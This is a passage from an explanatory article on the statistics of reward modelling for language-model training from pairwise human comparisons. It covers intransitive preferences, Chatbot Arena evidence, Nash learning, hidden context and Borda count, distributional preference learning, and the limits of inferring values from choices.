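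The comparison distribution also changes during ordinary development, because developers often train an assistant, collect comparisons of its new responses, fit the reward again and repeat. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) points out that the best-fitting reward then shifts between rounds because the responses change, even if the judges' preferences stay the same.

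Pukdee and colleagues prove that independently drawn winners and losers always fit the Bradley-Terry model, and conversely that any percentages that fit the model could have come from two independent text generators. They suggest treating draws that aren't independent as a warning sign that the model may well be wrong. This happens when a developer makes each winner by editing the loser, as someone might make toast B by correcting toast C.

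The fitted rewards alone don't show whether a single reward explains the choices. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of choice percentages so that they no longer followed the Bradley-Terry model but kept the same best-fitting reward. They then trained on samples from each version. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned rewards were about equally close to the target in both cases, but the predicted percentages were off by an average of 2.8 points for the original version and 6.6 points for the altered one.

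### Evidence from gambles

The best-known evidence of preference cycles is *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) by the psychologist Amos Tversky. He offered people pairs from a series of five gambles, each with a slightly better chance of winning and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. The odds of neighbouring gambles looked almost the same, so people tended to choose the larger prize. When they compared the first gamble with the last, the odds clearly differed, and they tended to choose the better odds. Tversky picked participants who had already shown this tendency in a preliminary session, so his results are good evidence that such cycles happen but don't show how common they are.

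In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reanalyzed his data and those of more than 20 other studies. They found that many of the results were consistent with people whose preferences are transitive on each occasion but change between occasions. For three options, this explanation is subject to the 66.7% limit above. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that language models' contradictory choices may similarly come from several coherent orderings instead of random noise.

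This dispute matters less for reward models than we might expect. Even if Regenwetter and colleagues are right that everyone's preferences are transitive, choices drawn from a mixture of transitive orders can still fail the cycle test, as they do in the toast example.

Counting cycles can also be misleading. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) had language models compare responses and recorded an intransitivity whenever a model preferred A to B and B to C but not A to C. A judge who tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, although Bradley-Terry with equal rewards describes that judge perfectly. To distinguish cyclic preferences from noise, we need repeated judgements of the same pairs.

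### Evidence from Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has repeated judgements because thousands of people vote on the same chatbots. Xing used a release of 57,477 votes on 64 chatbots, dropped the ties, and kept pairs with at least 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 chatbots.

The test splits the log odds into a part that some set of scores can reproduce and a cyclic part, which no set of scores can reproduce. If we square the log odds and weight them by how often each pair occurs, the two parts add up to the total, so we can calculate the cyclic part's share. It is about a third for the three toasts and was 4.2% in the Arena votes. Some of that 4.2% is chance, since even votes that followed Bradley-Terry exactly would show small cycles in a finite sample. Xing simulated 2,000 such data sets and found an average share of 2.5%, with one in twenty above 3.5%. If the votes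 did follow Bradley-Terry, the probability of a share of at least 4.2% would be 0.008.

No set of scores fits the votes exactly, but the best fit is close. When choices are near even, fitting Bradley-Terry amounts to dropping the cyclic part, and the resulting average divergence is one eighth of that part's mean square. This formula gives a loss of 0.0038 bits per vote (a fair coin toss carries one bit), and the actual loss was 0.0034. A rough correction for sampling noise leaves about 0.0013 bits, equivalent to an error of about two percentage points on a nearly even pair.

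The result is also somewhat fragile. It holds with minimums of 50 or 200 votes per pair, but counting ties as half a win for each side raises the probability to 0.06. No single loop of three chatbots stood out.

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used a much larger release of 1.8 million votes on 129 chatbots and predicted in advance where the model would fail. In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu imagined choosing between two recordings of the same piece of music. The recordings are so alike that a small difference decides the choice, whereas choosing between either one and something quite different is a matter of taste. Toasts B and C follow this pattern, and so should two versions of the same chatbot.

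The researchers modeled the log odds that one chatbot is preferred to another as the difference in their scores if the two are unrelated, and as a multiple of that difference if they are related.

| Relationship | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from the same company | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

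A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted 55% into 57% and a predicted 70% into 76%. For example, the larger version of Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their records against shared opponents predicted 60.3%. Related chatbots also tied more often, so judges tended either to see no difference or to agree on which was better. A 2025 release with newer chatbots and far fewer votes showed an effect in the same direction. In that release, the similarity of the answers' wording predicted the effect so well that knowing which company made the chatbots added almost nothing to the prediction.

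It is less clear how far these results apply to reward models. An Arena score rates a chatbot across many prompts, whereas a reward rates one response to one prompt, and pooling prompts can itself create violations. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with four language models as judges and 200 prompts. In a choice of three answers, they replaced an unrelated answer with a near-copy of one of the other two. Under Luce's axiom, this should not change the odds between those two. When they pooled the prompts, the near-copy took votes disproportionately from the answer it resembled, shifting the log odds by 0.10. Within individual prompts, the average shift was only 0.03 and the interval included zero, although two of the four judges still showed a clear effect. Related chatbots tend to do well on the same prompts, which probably explains part of the difference.

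### Modelling preferences directly

Even when no reward fits the judges' percentages, a developer can model the percentages directly. Munos and colleagues train a preference model, which reads a prompt and two responses and outputs the probability that a person would choose the first. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, it learns the true percentage for every pair that judges see, so showing them A against B ten times as often would not change the result. With limited data, the model will still be more accurate on the kinds of pairs it has seen most.

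A preference model needs a different training goal, since there is no longer a reward to maximise. Call the assistant's way of responding its policy, $\pi$, which may involve chance, and let $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ be the probability that people prefer its response to that of a rival policy $\pi'$. Munos and colleagues look for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

the policy that does best against its most dangerous rival. Such a policy wins at least half the time against any other. Game theorists call it a Nash equilibrium, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also uses the name von Neumann winner.

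For the toasts, the best policy is to always write A, since it beats both of the others. For the 70% cycle, the best policy is to write a brief, a funny or a thorough response with equal probability, because an assistant that always wrote the brief one would lose 70% of the time to one that always wrote the thorough one. If brief beat funny 90% of the time and the other percentages stayed at 70%, the best mix would be 25% brief, 25% funny and 50% thorough. The thorough response's share rises because it beats the brief one, which now wins more often.

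Even when Bradley-Terry is true, the option with the highest average reward may not be the one people prefer more often. Munos and colleagues give an example with rewards of 0, 0.69 and 2.20 for a poor, a decent and an excellent response. Suppose the assistant can only get the excellent response by taking a risk that produces the poor one two times out of three. Taking the risk gives an average reward of 0.73, slightly more than the decent response. The excellent response's high reward raises that average, but however high it is, the excellent response can win only the third of comparisons in which it appears. In the rest, the decent response is compared with the poor one and usually wins, so people would prefer the decent response 50.5% of the time overall.

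Munos and colleagues train the assistant by having it write one response while a blend of the current assistant and its starting version writes another. The reward is the preference model's probability that people would choose the first. They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, with a large language model as the judge. The best version beat an assistant trained on an ordinary reward model 59.8% of the time, while a version trained only against copies of itself won 48.9% of the time against the same opponent. The researchers warn that the comparison isn't fair, because the result also depends on how good the reward model and preference model were. Colaço Carr and colleagues are more confident, and write that such methods consistently outperform reward maximisation on short tasks.

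Other researchers keep a separate description of each response but make it richer than one number. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on the General Preference Model, which gives each response a list of coordinates. In the simplest case there are two, and the log odds of $y$ over $y'$ are

$$v_1(y)\,v_2(y') - v_2(y)\,v_1(y').$$

If the second coordinate is always 1, this reduces to the difference between the first coordinates, which is Bradley-Terry. But if three responses lie at equal angles around a circle, each beats the next, and a radius of 0.99 reproduces the 70% cycle. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) takes another approach, based on the split into scores and cycles that Xing used.

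### The case for keeping one number

Giving up the reward has practical drawbacks. A reward model can find the best of 100 candidate responses by scoring each one, whereas comparing every pair takes 4,950 evaluations and may not produce a winner. The ideal policy may also choose its response at random. That seems harmless for wedding toasts, but a patient could reasonably object to a chatbot that chooses among three kinds of medical advice this way. And a preference model reproduces the judges' oversights. It would learn that people choose A over C 55% of the time, but not that they would choose A more often if they noticed the typo.

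A single score can also predict well when the model behind it is wrong. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) found that real games don't follow a Bradley-Terry model with fixed strengths. Even so, Elo ratings, which give each player a single score, predicted results better than more complex methods in several games, including chess, Go, tennis and Scrabble. A more flexible model has more parameters to estimate, and with limited data the added estimation error can outweigh the benefit of flexibility.

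Bakshi and colleagues found much the same in the Arena votes. General preference models and other flexible alternatives improved predictions on held-out votes by at most about 0.02%, and did worse than plain Bradley-Terry on pairs of chatbots they hadn't seen. A correction with four to six extra parameters did better, mostly because it predicted ties. Applying the version based on family relationships between chatbots to the 1.8 million votes hardly changed the order of the leaderboard, since about 89% of the votes were between unrelated chatbots.

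Small violations rarely change the order much, because the fit can reverse a pair only if its error on that pair is larger than the majority's lead over 50%. If the typical error is two percentage points, as in Xing's test, most reversals will be between options that people like almost equally. The fit reverses the toasts because its errors on them are 14 points.

This seems a good defence of giving each chatbot one score, but it is weaker for reward models, because two responses from the same assistant to the same prompt are often near-copies, and the assistant's training depends on telling them apart. Bakshi and colleagues checked this in the summary comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected. Choices between two summaries from the same model were 1.17 times as decisive as the scores implied, but the effect didn't appear in the training portion alone, so they regard the question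 as unresolved. If all the comparisons came from one assistant, a constant multiplier would only rescale the rewards. The ratios between gaps in reward would be wrong only if the developer also used comparisons between different assistants, because the same gap would then produce different preference percentages in the two groups.

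## When judges disagree and one reward is fitted to all of them

Each judge in the toast example ranked the toasts consistently, but no single reward fitted all their choices because the data mixed four kinds of judge without recording which kind made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judge's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive.

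The most obvious hidden context is the judge's identity, which the reward model doesn't see. The date is also hidden context if tastes change over the year, and so are the instructions if a developer pools comparisons from people judging helpfulness with comparisons from people judging harmlessness. Even a judge's passing errors count, because the reward model doesn't see those either. Nearly every data set therefore has some hidden context, but some kinds do much more damage than others.

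### The student-aid example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company whose chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. The company asks its customers whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. Most customers are well off and would rather read about something else.

Say that 80% of the students are well off, a share that Siththaranjan and colleagues also use. To put illustrative figures on the utilities, let the grant information cost a well-off student 1 unit, for a moment's boredom, and let it be worth 10 units to a low-income student. The average effect of including it is

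$$0.8 \times (-1) + 0.2 \times 10 = +1.2.$$

If every student chooses the answer that is better for her, 80% choose the one without the grant. The fitted reward of the grant answer is then lower by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. If the students had instead reported their gains and losses as numbers, ordinary least-squares regression would have returned the average, +1.2, but their choices show only which answer each student prefers.

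### Borda count

An option's Borda count is its average probability of being preferred to the other options. With $n$ options, and $p_{ab}$ for the probability that a randomly drawn judge prefers $a$ to $b$,

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} p_{ab}.$$

The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent rule for elections in the 18th century. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below them.

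Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if judges see all pairs equally often and every option can have its own score, the fitted rewards rank the options by Borda count. This follows from the balance condition, because an option's total wins then determine its rank. The result holds whatever the hidden context is.

For consistent judges, the Borda count of $a$ is also the average, over judges, of the share of other options each judge ranks below $a$. This in effect replaces each judge's utilities with ranks. With only two answers, a gain of 10 and a loss of 1 each count as one place, so the well-off majority wins.

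With more answers, ranks can carry some information about the strength of preferences. Suppose the developer tests eleven answers instead of two. For low-income students, the grant answer is worth 10, the answer without it 0, and the other nine 1 to 9, so they rank the grant answer ten places above the answer without it. Well-off students rank it just one place below. The grant answer now leads by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 places on average, and gets the higher reward, even though 80% of students would still choose the answer without it over the grant answer. But the result depends on which nine other answers the developer included.

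A judge's utility for an option is the average over all judges plus her personal deviation. If the deviations for different options are independent and follow the same distribution, the fitted order matches the order of average utility, apart from some unusual distributions. Momentary slips of attention may come close to meeting this condition, but differences in income don't, because they matter a lot for some answers and hardly at all for others. In the example, deviations for the grant answer are −2.2 for 80% of students and +8.8 for the rest, while the answer without the grant is worth 0 to everyone and so has no deviations.

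Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward can rank two options in the wrong order even if, in every pair, most judges choose the option with the higher average utility.

### Why the average can't be recovered

Another training method wouldn't solve the problem. In a second population, the information might be worth only 1 to low-income students, making the average effect −0.6. The students would still split 80 to 20, so any algorithm must give both populations the same answer, which will be wrong for one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities, even from unlimited comparisons of this kind.

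The proof assumes that judges never err once the hidden context is fixed. Noise might help, since we can infer the size of a single judge's reward gaps from her mistakes. The table shows what happens if every student follows the Bradley-Terry formula with the same inverse temperature.

| Students' choices | Share choosing the grant answer | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 20% | −1.39 |
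| Inverse temperature of 1 | 41.5% | −0.34 |
| Inverse temperature of 0.3 | 53.1% | +0.12 |

Noise helps here. At an inverse temperature of 0.3, well-off students choose the grant answer 43% of the time because they barely mind the information, while low-income students still choose it 95% of the time, so the fitted reward has the right sign. But knowing the inverse temperature isn't enough to find the average. At an inverse temperature of 1, these students together choose the grant answer 41.5% of the time, and so would a population in which everybody loses 0.34 from the information.

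Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) that this failure occurs under every continuous choice model, not just the logistic one. With at least two options and two types of judge, anonymous comparisons don't determine the order of the options' average rewards. An earlier result by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang covered Bradley-Terry.

### Estimating a spread of rewards

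Siththaranjan and colleagues' own proposal is to detect hidden context. In distributional preference learning, the model gives each response a range of possible utilities instead of a single number. One version outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response, and predicts

$$P(a \text{ chosen over } b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

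where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. Another version spreads probability over a fixed list of utility values. The spread is supposed to represent disagreement between contexts, so it shouldn't disappear as the developer collects more data.

A summary measure, $r^2$, gives the share of the variation in utility that the responses themselves explain:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means} + \text{average of the variances}}.$$

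Lower values suggest more hidden context. The researchers tested this in 2023 on HH-RLHF, a public data set from Anthropic. Half of its comparisons record which response was more helpful, and the other half record which was more harmless. The researchers trained models on each half and on both together. The combined model's training data did not show which instructions a judge had followed.

They also collected prompts designed to trick a chatbot into answering harmful requests, each with a safe and an unsafe response. One prompt is a request for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The unsafe-preference column shows how often an ordinary reward model scored the unsafe response higher.

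| Training data | $r^2$, mean-and-variance version | $r^2$, list version | Unsafe response preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 0.89 | 0.63 | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless | 0.77 | 0.53 | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Both versions gave their lowest $r^2$ for the combined data, as they should have. The $r^2$ values themselves are hard to interpret, because the two versions give very different values for the same comparisons. The reward fitted to the combined data scored the unsafe response higher a quarter of the time, probably because such responses often look very helpful.

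Adding a spread reduced these failures only when responses were ranked by a pessimistic score. This score is the value that 1% of a response's estimated distribution falls below, so it penalises responses with a large spread. When responses were ranked by their means, the distributional models trained on the combined data preferred the unsafe response 30.5% and 32.1% of the time, slightly more often than the ordinary model did. With the pessimistic score, the rates fell to 20.3% for the mean-and-variance version and 13.4% for the list version. Accuracy on helpfulness dropped from 68.4% to 66.4% in the mean-and-variance version and stayed at 66.2% in the list version.

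Later theory makes the estimated spread harder to trust. Shirali and colleagues prove that if the comparisons are anonymous, nearly all standard training methods, those that minimise an average loss over the data, can't reliably estimate how much reward gaps vary between judges. Distributional preference learning gets an estimate by assuming a shape for the variation and treating the two responses' utilities as separate draws, although the same judge evaluates both. In the student-aid example, an 80–20 split puts the grant answer's mean 0.84 combined standard deviations below the other answer's. The model can't give the grant answer the higher mean, because a normal distribution can't represent a majority that loses a little and a minority that gains a lot.

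The 2023 result is still decent evidence that the method can detect a large conflict between two sets of instructions, but it is much weaker evidence that the spread for a given response measures how much judges disagree about it.

### How much average utility is lost

Getting the order wrong may reduce average utility a little or a lot. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss with a ratio called distortion. It is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained system, in the worst case over all possible populations.

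They put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The answer that mentions the grant could be worth 1 to low-income students and 0 to the others, while the answer that omits it is worth 0 to low-income students and 0.1 to the others. The averages are 0.2 and 0.08, so choosing the wrong answer gives a ratio of 2.5.

Gölz and colleagues assume that each person follows Bradley-Terry with her own utilities and a shared inverse temperature $\beta$. If each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

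$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

This is 1.08 for a $\beta$ of 1, 2.5 for 5, and 5.0 for 10. The worst case gets worse as judges become more consistent, because very weak and very strong preferences then both lead to the same choice nearly every time, so the percentages are a poorer measure of how much people care.

The loss comes from the bend in the logistic curve. If the chance of choosing an option rose in a straight line with its utility, counting choices would give an unbiased estimate of total utility, and with enough judges the developer could find the best option. The loss is limited because the curve lies between two straight lines. But in voting theory without random choices, the unavoidable loss grows with the number of options.

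Standard reward modelling has more distortion than the minimum possible. Gölz and colleagues describe it as fitting the utilities of one "mythical user" to the whole population. If the assistant isn't kept close to its starting model, the distortion is at least about $\beta$ and at most of the order of $\beta^2$. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed, achieves the minimum of about $\beta/2$.

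Training usually limits how far the assistant can move from its starting model, which makes the difference larger. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee, but the distortion of reward modelling can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and may be unbounded if the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently. These are worst cases over all populations and starting models, so ordinary training may lose much less, but even unlimited comparisons don't guarantee that it will.

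### Asking the same judge again

With an inverse temperature of 1, the original mixed population of students and the uniform one, in which everybody loses 0.34, produce identical percentages. Having each student compare the same two answers twice would distinguish them. A student's two choices would agree 68.5% of the time in the mixed population, because low-income students would almost always choose the grant, but only 51.4% of the time in the uniform one.

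Shirali and colleagues use such links between answers to estimate how much reward gaps vary between judges, and then correct direct preference optimisation for that variation. In one simulation, three types of judge had different preferences. The average reward was highest near the favourite responses of two of the types. The corrected method moved the assistant towards those responses, while the ordinary method moved it towards a compromise between them.

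Another approach is to show each pair to a panel with one judge from every type and keep only unanimous verdicts. Among those verdicts, the odds of $a$ over $b$ are the product of the individual judges' odds, so under Bradley-Terry their logarithm is the sum of the judges' reward gaps. For a panel of four well-off students and one low-income student, the gaps sum to −4 + 10 = 6, and dividing by five gives the correct average of 1.2. About 400 unanimous panels would choose the grant answer for each one that chose against it.

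The drawback is that only about one panel in 190 would be unanimous, so almost all the data would be discarded. Shirali and colleagues studied methods that train the assistant directly on such panels. They prove that with more than three types of judge, any loss in the class they study must discard the disagreements to guarantee that it eventually finds the best average. When they simulated three types who preferred different lengths, a reward model trained on unanimous verdicts agreed with the true average reward on 93.9% of test pairs, compared with 89.6% for one trained on anonymous comparisons. Fitting a separate reward model to each type and averaging them would use all the data, but the developer has to know each judge's type.

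*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) studies how many times each judge must repeat a comparison if her type is unknown. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest difference in average utility that the developer needs to detect. An obvious method estimates each judge's utility gap from her repeated choices, cuts off estimates outside the possible range, and averages the rest. This can require a number of repeats proportional to $1/\Delta^2$, because cutting off high estimates makes the strongest preferences look weaker than they are.

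Aiyer and Shao do better by changing how they score each judge. If she chose the grant answer $w$ times and the other answer $l$ times, her score is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left[\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1w\right)-\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1l\right)\right].$$

The average of this score approaches the true gap exponentially fast as repeats are added, so the number of repeats only has to grow with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$. Halving the gap adds a fixed number of repeats, whereas the obvious method could need four times as many. Aiyer and Shao also prove that no method can do fundamentally better in the worst case. A randomised version usually stops early but occasionally continues for much longer, and it needs only a constant number of repeats per judge on average.

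In the student-aid example with an inverse temperature of 1, the average score first becomes positive at 31 repeats. At that point, a low-income student who picks the grant every time scores 4.03, which is far below her actual gain of 10 but enough to outweigh four well-off students at about −1 each.

The result makes two strong assumptions, that the developer knows $\beta$ and that each repeat is a fresh draw. A real student would remember her answer and give it again, which would make every preference look strong. Repeats are also scarce in practice. Aiyer and Shao point out that a January 2024 data set from Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, spread over different prompts.

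### Models with several types of judge

Instead of looking only for the average, a developer can model the disagreement. The simplest way is a mixture, which assumes a small number of types, each with its own reward function. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, fit such a mixture without knowing who belongs to which type. Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

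1. Using the current guess about each type's preferences, calculate the probability that each judge belongs to each type.
2. Retrain one language model per type on all the comparisons, weighted by those probabilities.

For instance, if two types of judge are equally common, and a judge makes a choice that the first type makes 80% of the time and the second 40%, she has a 67% chance of belonging to the first type. After three such choices the chance is 89%, and after ten it is 99.9%. A single comparison per judge therefore gives the algorithm little evidence of the judge's type.

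Another kind of model gives each judge personal weights on a shared list of features. If $\psi(x,y)$ lists features of a response, such as its accuracy and warmth, judge $i$'s reward is

$$r_i(x,y) = w_i \cdot \psi(x,y).$$

Researchers call this a low-rank model when training has to learn the features as well as the weights. For 1,000 judges and 10,000 responses, a full table of rewards has ten million numbers, but a model with five features needs only 5,000 weights and 50,000 feature values.

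Such a model can predict every choice correctly without identifying the features. A judge who gives accuracy a weight of 2 and warmth a weight of 1 assigns the same rewards as one who gives "accuracy plus warmth" a weight of 1.5 and "accuracy minus warmth" a weight of 0.5. Psychologists have the same difficulty naming the factors behind test scores. Developers can avoid the problem by fixing the features in advance, but then they may leave out something judges care about.

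### Two options or three

Even when the features are known, comparisons of two responses may not reveal how judges' tastes vary. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this with judges whose tastes are exact opposites. If half give formality a weight of 2 and half give it a weight of −2, every pair splits 50–50, as it would if nobody cared about formality. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether a split reflects lasting differences between judges or comes from making people choose when they have no clear preference.

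Asking judges to choose among three responses distinguishes a divided population from an indifferent one. Suppose the responses have formality 1, 0 and −1. In the divided population, judges choose each extreme about 44% of the time and the middle response about 12% of the time. If no judge cared about formality, each response would be chosen a third of the time.

Chidambaram and colleagues take the general result from a 2012 theorem by the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues. The theorem assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that choices follow the logistic formula for several options. With unlimited judges, one choice from three options per judge then determines the whole distribution of weights under three conditions: very large weights are rare enough, the features vary in every direction, and the responses a judge sees don't depend on her tastes.

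Three-way choices are a "necessity", as the paper's title puts it, only when each judge answers once. Chidambaram and colleagues also show that a judge's weights can be determined if she compares many different pairs, although the number of pairs has to grow with the number of features.

Finding the average weight doesn't always require a third option either. When two responses differ by a small amount $d$ in one feature, the logistic curve is nearly straight, and the share of judges choosing the one with more of it is about $\tfrac12 + \bar{w}d/4$, where $\bar{w}$ is the average weight. So we could estimate the average from comparisons between nearly identical responses, even with one answer per judge. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, which allow a judge's utilities for different options to be unrelated. But it would take an enormous number of comparisons, and judges would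 still have to respond to tiny differences exactly as the formula predicts.

The experiments give modest support to three-way choices. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated judges with three personalities, each judge choosing once between descriptive phrases. Two of the personalities were exact opposites. Moving from two options to three raised accuracy from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposites and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other, but lowered it from 65.1% to 63.4% for the third personality. Models given each judge's type reached 71% to 77%.

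In a second test, simulated users from four countries answered 32 opinion questions each. In every country, the mixture separated preferred from rejected answers by a wider margin than a single model did. It was more accurate for Britain and Pakistan but less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico, by less than three percentage points in each case.

If the developer can tell which type a user belongs to, the chatbot can mention grants only to the students who need them. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this to replacing a single-winner election with one that elects a committee. Somebody still has to decide which committee member answers a new user, and the developer may want to give everybody the same answer on questions of fact or safety.

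### Is Borda count a bad rule?

When one assistant has to serve everyone, the developer needs some way to combine preferences, and Borda count is a reasonable choice. It gives every judge the same influence, doesn't require anyone to decide whether one person's gain is larger than another's, and limits the influence of people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues criticise its result in the student-aid case, but they also say that catering to such people could be "quite dangerous".

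A single reward fitted to all judges also tends to favour compromises. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one third of readers love long summaries, one third love short ones, and one third slightly prefer medium length.

| Summary | First group | Second group | Third group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

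Medium summaries narrowly have the highest Borda count, since they win 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the others. Shirali and colleagues call this "mediocrity promotion". A defender of Borda count could reply that only the medium summary leaves nobody with 0.

Its dependence on the comparison distribution, which decided the winner among the toasts, is harder to defend. If judges see some options more often than others, the fitted reward follows a weighted Borda count. Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys of the US public. Changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda order for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. In half the cases where the order could change, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability from some answers to others was enough. Because these rewards come from survey responses,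 the figures describe how sensitive the rule is on plausible opinions, not how often real reward models fail.

Average utility doesn't have this defect, and it accounts for how much people gain or lose. *The Sign Estimator* similarly finds that standard fitting can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. Shirali and colleagues also argue that some alternatives to an average aren't well defined. Comparisons don't determine each judge's zero point, so adding 100 to all of one judge's rewards could change the result of a rule such as "maximise the reward of the worst-off judge". They prove, under some technical conditions, that if the combined reward of a response can depend only on the judges' rewards for that response, only a weighted sum avoids this problem.

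Because rewards learned from comparisons have no fixed zero, Chidambaram and colleagues measure how far each group falls short of what the best assistant for that group would give it, then minimise the largest shortfall. On the survey data, this reduced the largest shortfall from 3.18 with an ordinary single model to 1.73.

The unit of measurement is a more serious problem for average utility, because choices alone can't distinguish careful judges with weak preferences from careless judges with strong ones. Aiyer and Shao assume the same known $\beta$ for everybody, so in effect they measure how much each judge cares by how consistent her choices are. If low-income students were just more careful readers, their estimated gain would be too large. The case for the average is strongest when there is outside evidence about the stakes, as there is for a grant that decides whether someone can afford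 college.

Judges may also misreport their preferences to influence the result, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this can work under Borda count. Suppose three judges rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If each judge compares every pair, B wins seven comparisons, A six and C two, so B gets the highest reward. If two of A's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B drops to five wins and A, still with six, comes first.

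Judges could also distort an average estimated from repeated choices by exaggerating their preferences. A well-off student could choose the answer without the grant all 31 times and score −4.03 instead of about −1. If every well-off student did this, the average would fall from just above zero to about −2.4. Numerical ratings would make exaggeration even easier.

Paid contractors seldom have a stake in which response wins and rarely know what else is being compared, so deliberate misreporting is probably a minor problem in their data. It could matter more when a company trains on feedback from its own users, who may care a lot about how the chatbot treats a political question and can organise to give the same feedback.

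## When judges are noisy, inattentive or see only part of the outcome

If every comparison comes from one judge, the developer doesn't have to combine different people's preferences. But the judge's choices still reflect her mistakes as well as her values, and the developer can't tell the two apart from the choices alone.

### One behaviour, many explanations

Suppose a judge always picks the longer of two answers. At least four explanations fit.

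| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Long answers | She picks whatever she values more |
| Short answers | She picks whatever she values less |
| Nothing in particular | She picks the longer answer out of habit |
| Accurate answers | She takes length as a sign of accuracy |

All four explanations predict the same choice in every comparison. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe each explanation as a reward function paired with a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward, because the planner can be a fixed rule that ignores the reward. Without further assumptions, the judge could value anything. They also give Tom Everitt and colleagues' result that whatever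 an assistant does when it can't rule out any reward function, there is one under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible assistant could lose under any reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists usually do, doesn't help here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Any pair that fits contains enough information to reproduce the judge's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The first three explanations add only a line or two to that program, which is the rule "pick the longer answer". The fourth, sensible explanation must also include an account of accuracy and of why the judge confuses it with length, so it is probably more complex than the silly ones. Reversing both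 halves of the sensible explanation adds almost nothing to its program, and gives a judge who values inaccuracy and systematically acts against her values.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the sensible explanation is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann admit this. They argue that their conclusion holds in "reasonable" languages, but they don't fully prove it.

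More data wouldn't help either. A later post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, points out that when two theories make identical predictions, their relative probability never changes. Every comparison is equally probable under the sensible explanation and its reverse, so a developer who starts out nine times as confident in the sensible one will still be nine times as confident after a million comparisons.

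### Assumptions from outside the data

A developer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by assuming something about the judge's procedure or values. One such assumption is Bradley-Terry, under which a judge is more likely to choose whatever she values more. This leaves only the first explanation in the table, so if the fourth is true, the developer will get the judge's values wrong.

The developer could instead assume some of the judge's values. She presumably values correct sums more than incorrect ones, so the developer can ask her to compare short correct sums with long incorrect ones. If she picks the long ones, length is misleading her. The developer can then assume that length misleads her similarly on questions whose answers nobody has checked. The developer could also assume that her verdict after an hour with a reference book reflects her values better than her first impression does.

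These assumptions must come from outside the comparisons, because the comparisons would look the same if the assumptions were false. Even if the judge says that she picked the long answer in a hurry and regrets it, the developer must still assume that she means it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and compare their result to David Hume's point that facts alone don't tell us what ought to be. They note that people often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally, so we must already share many of these assumptions.

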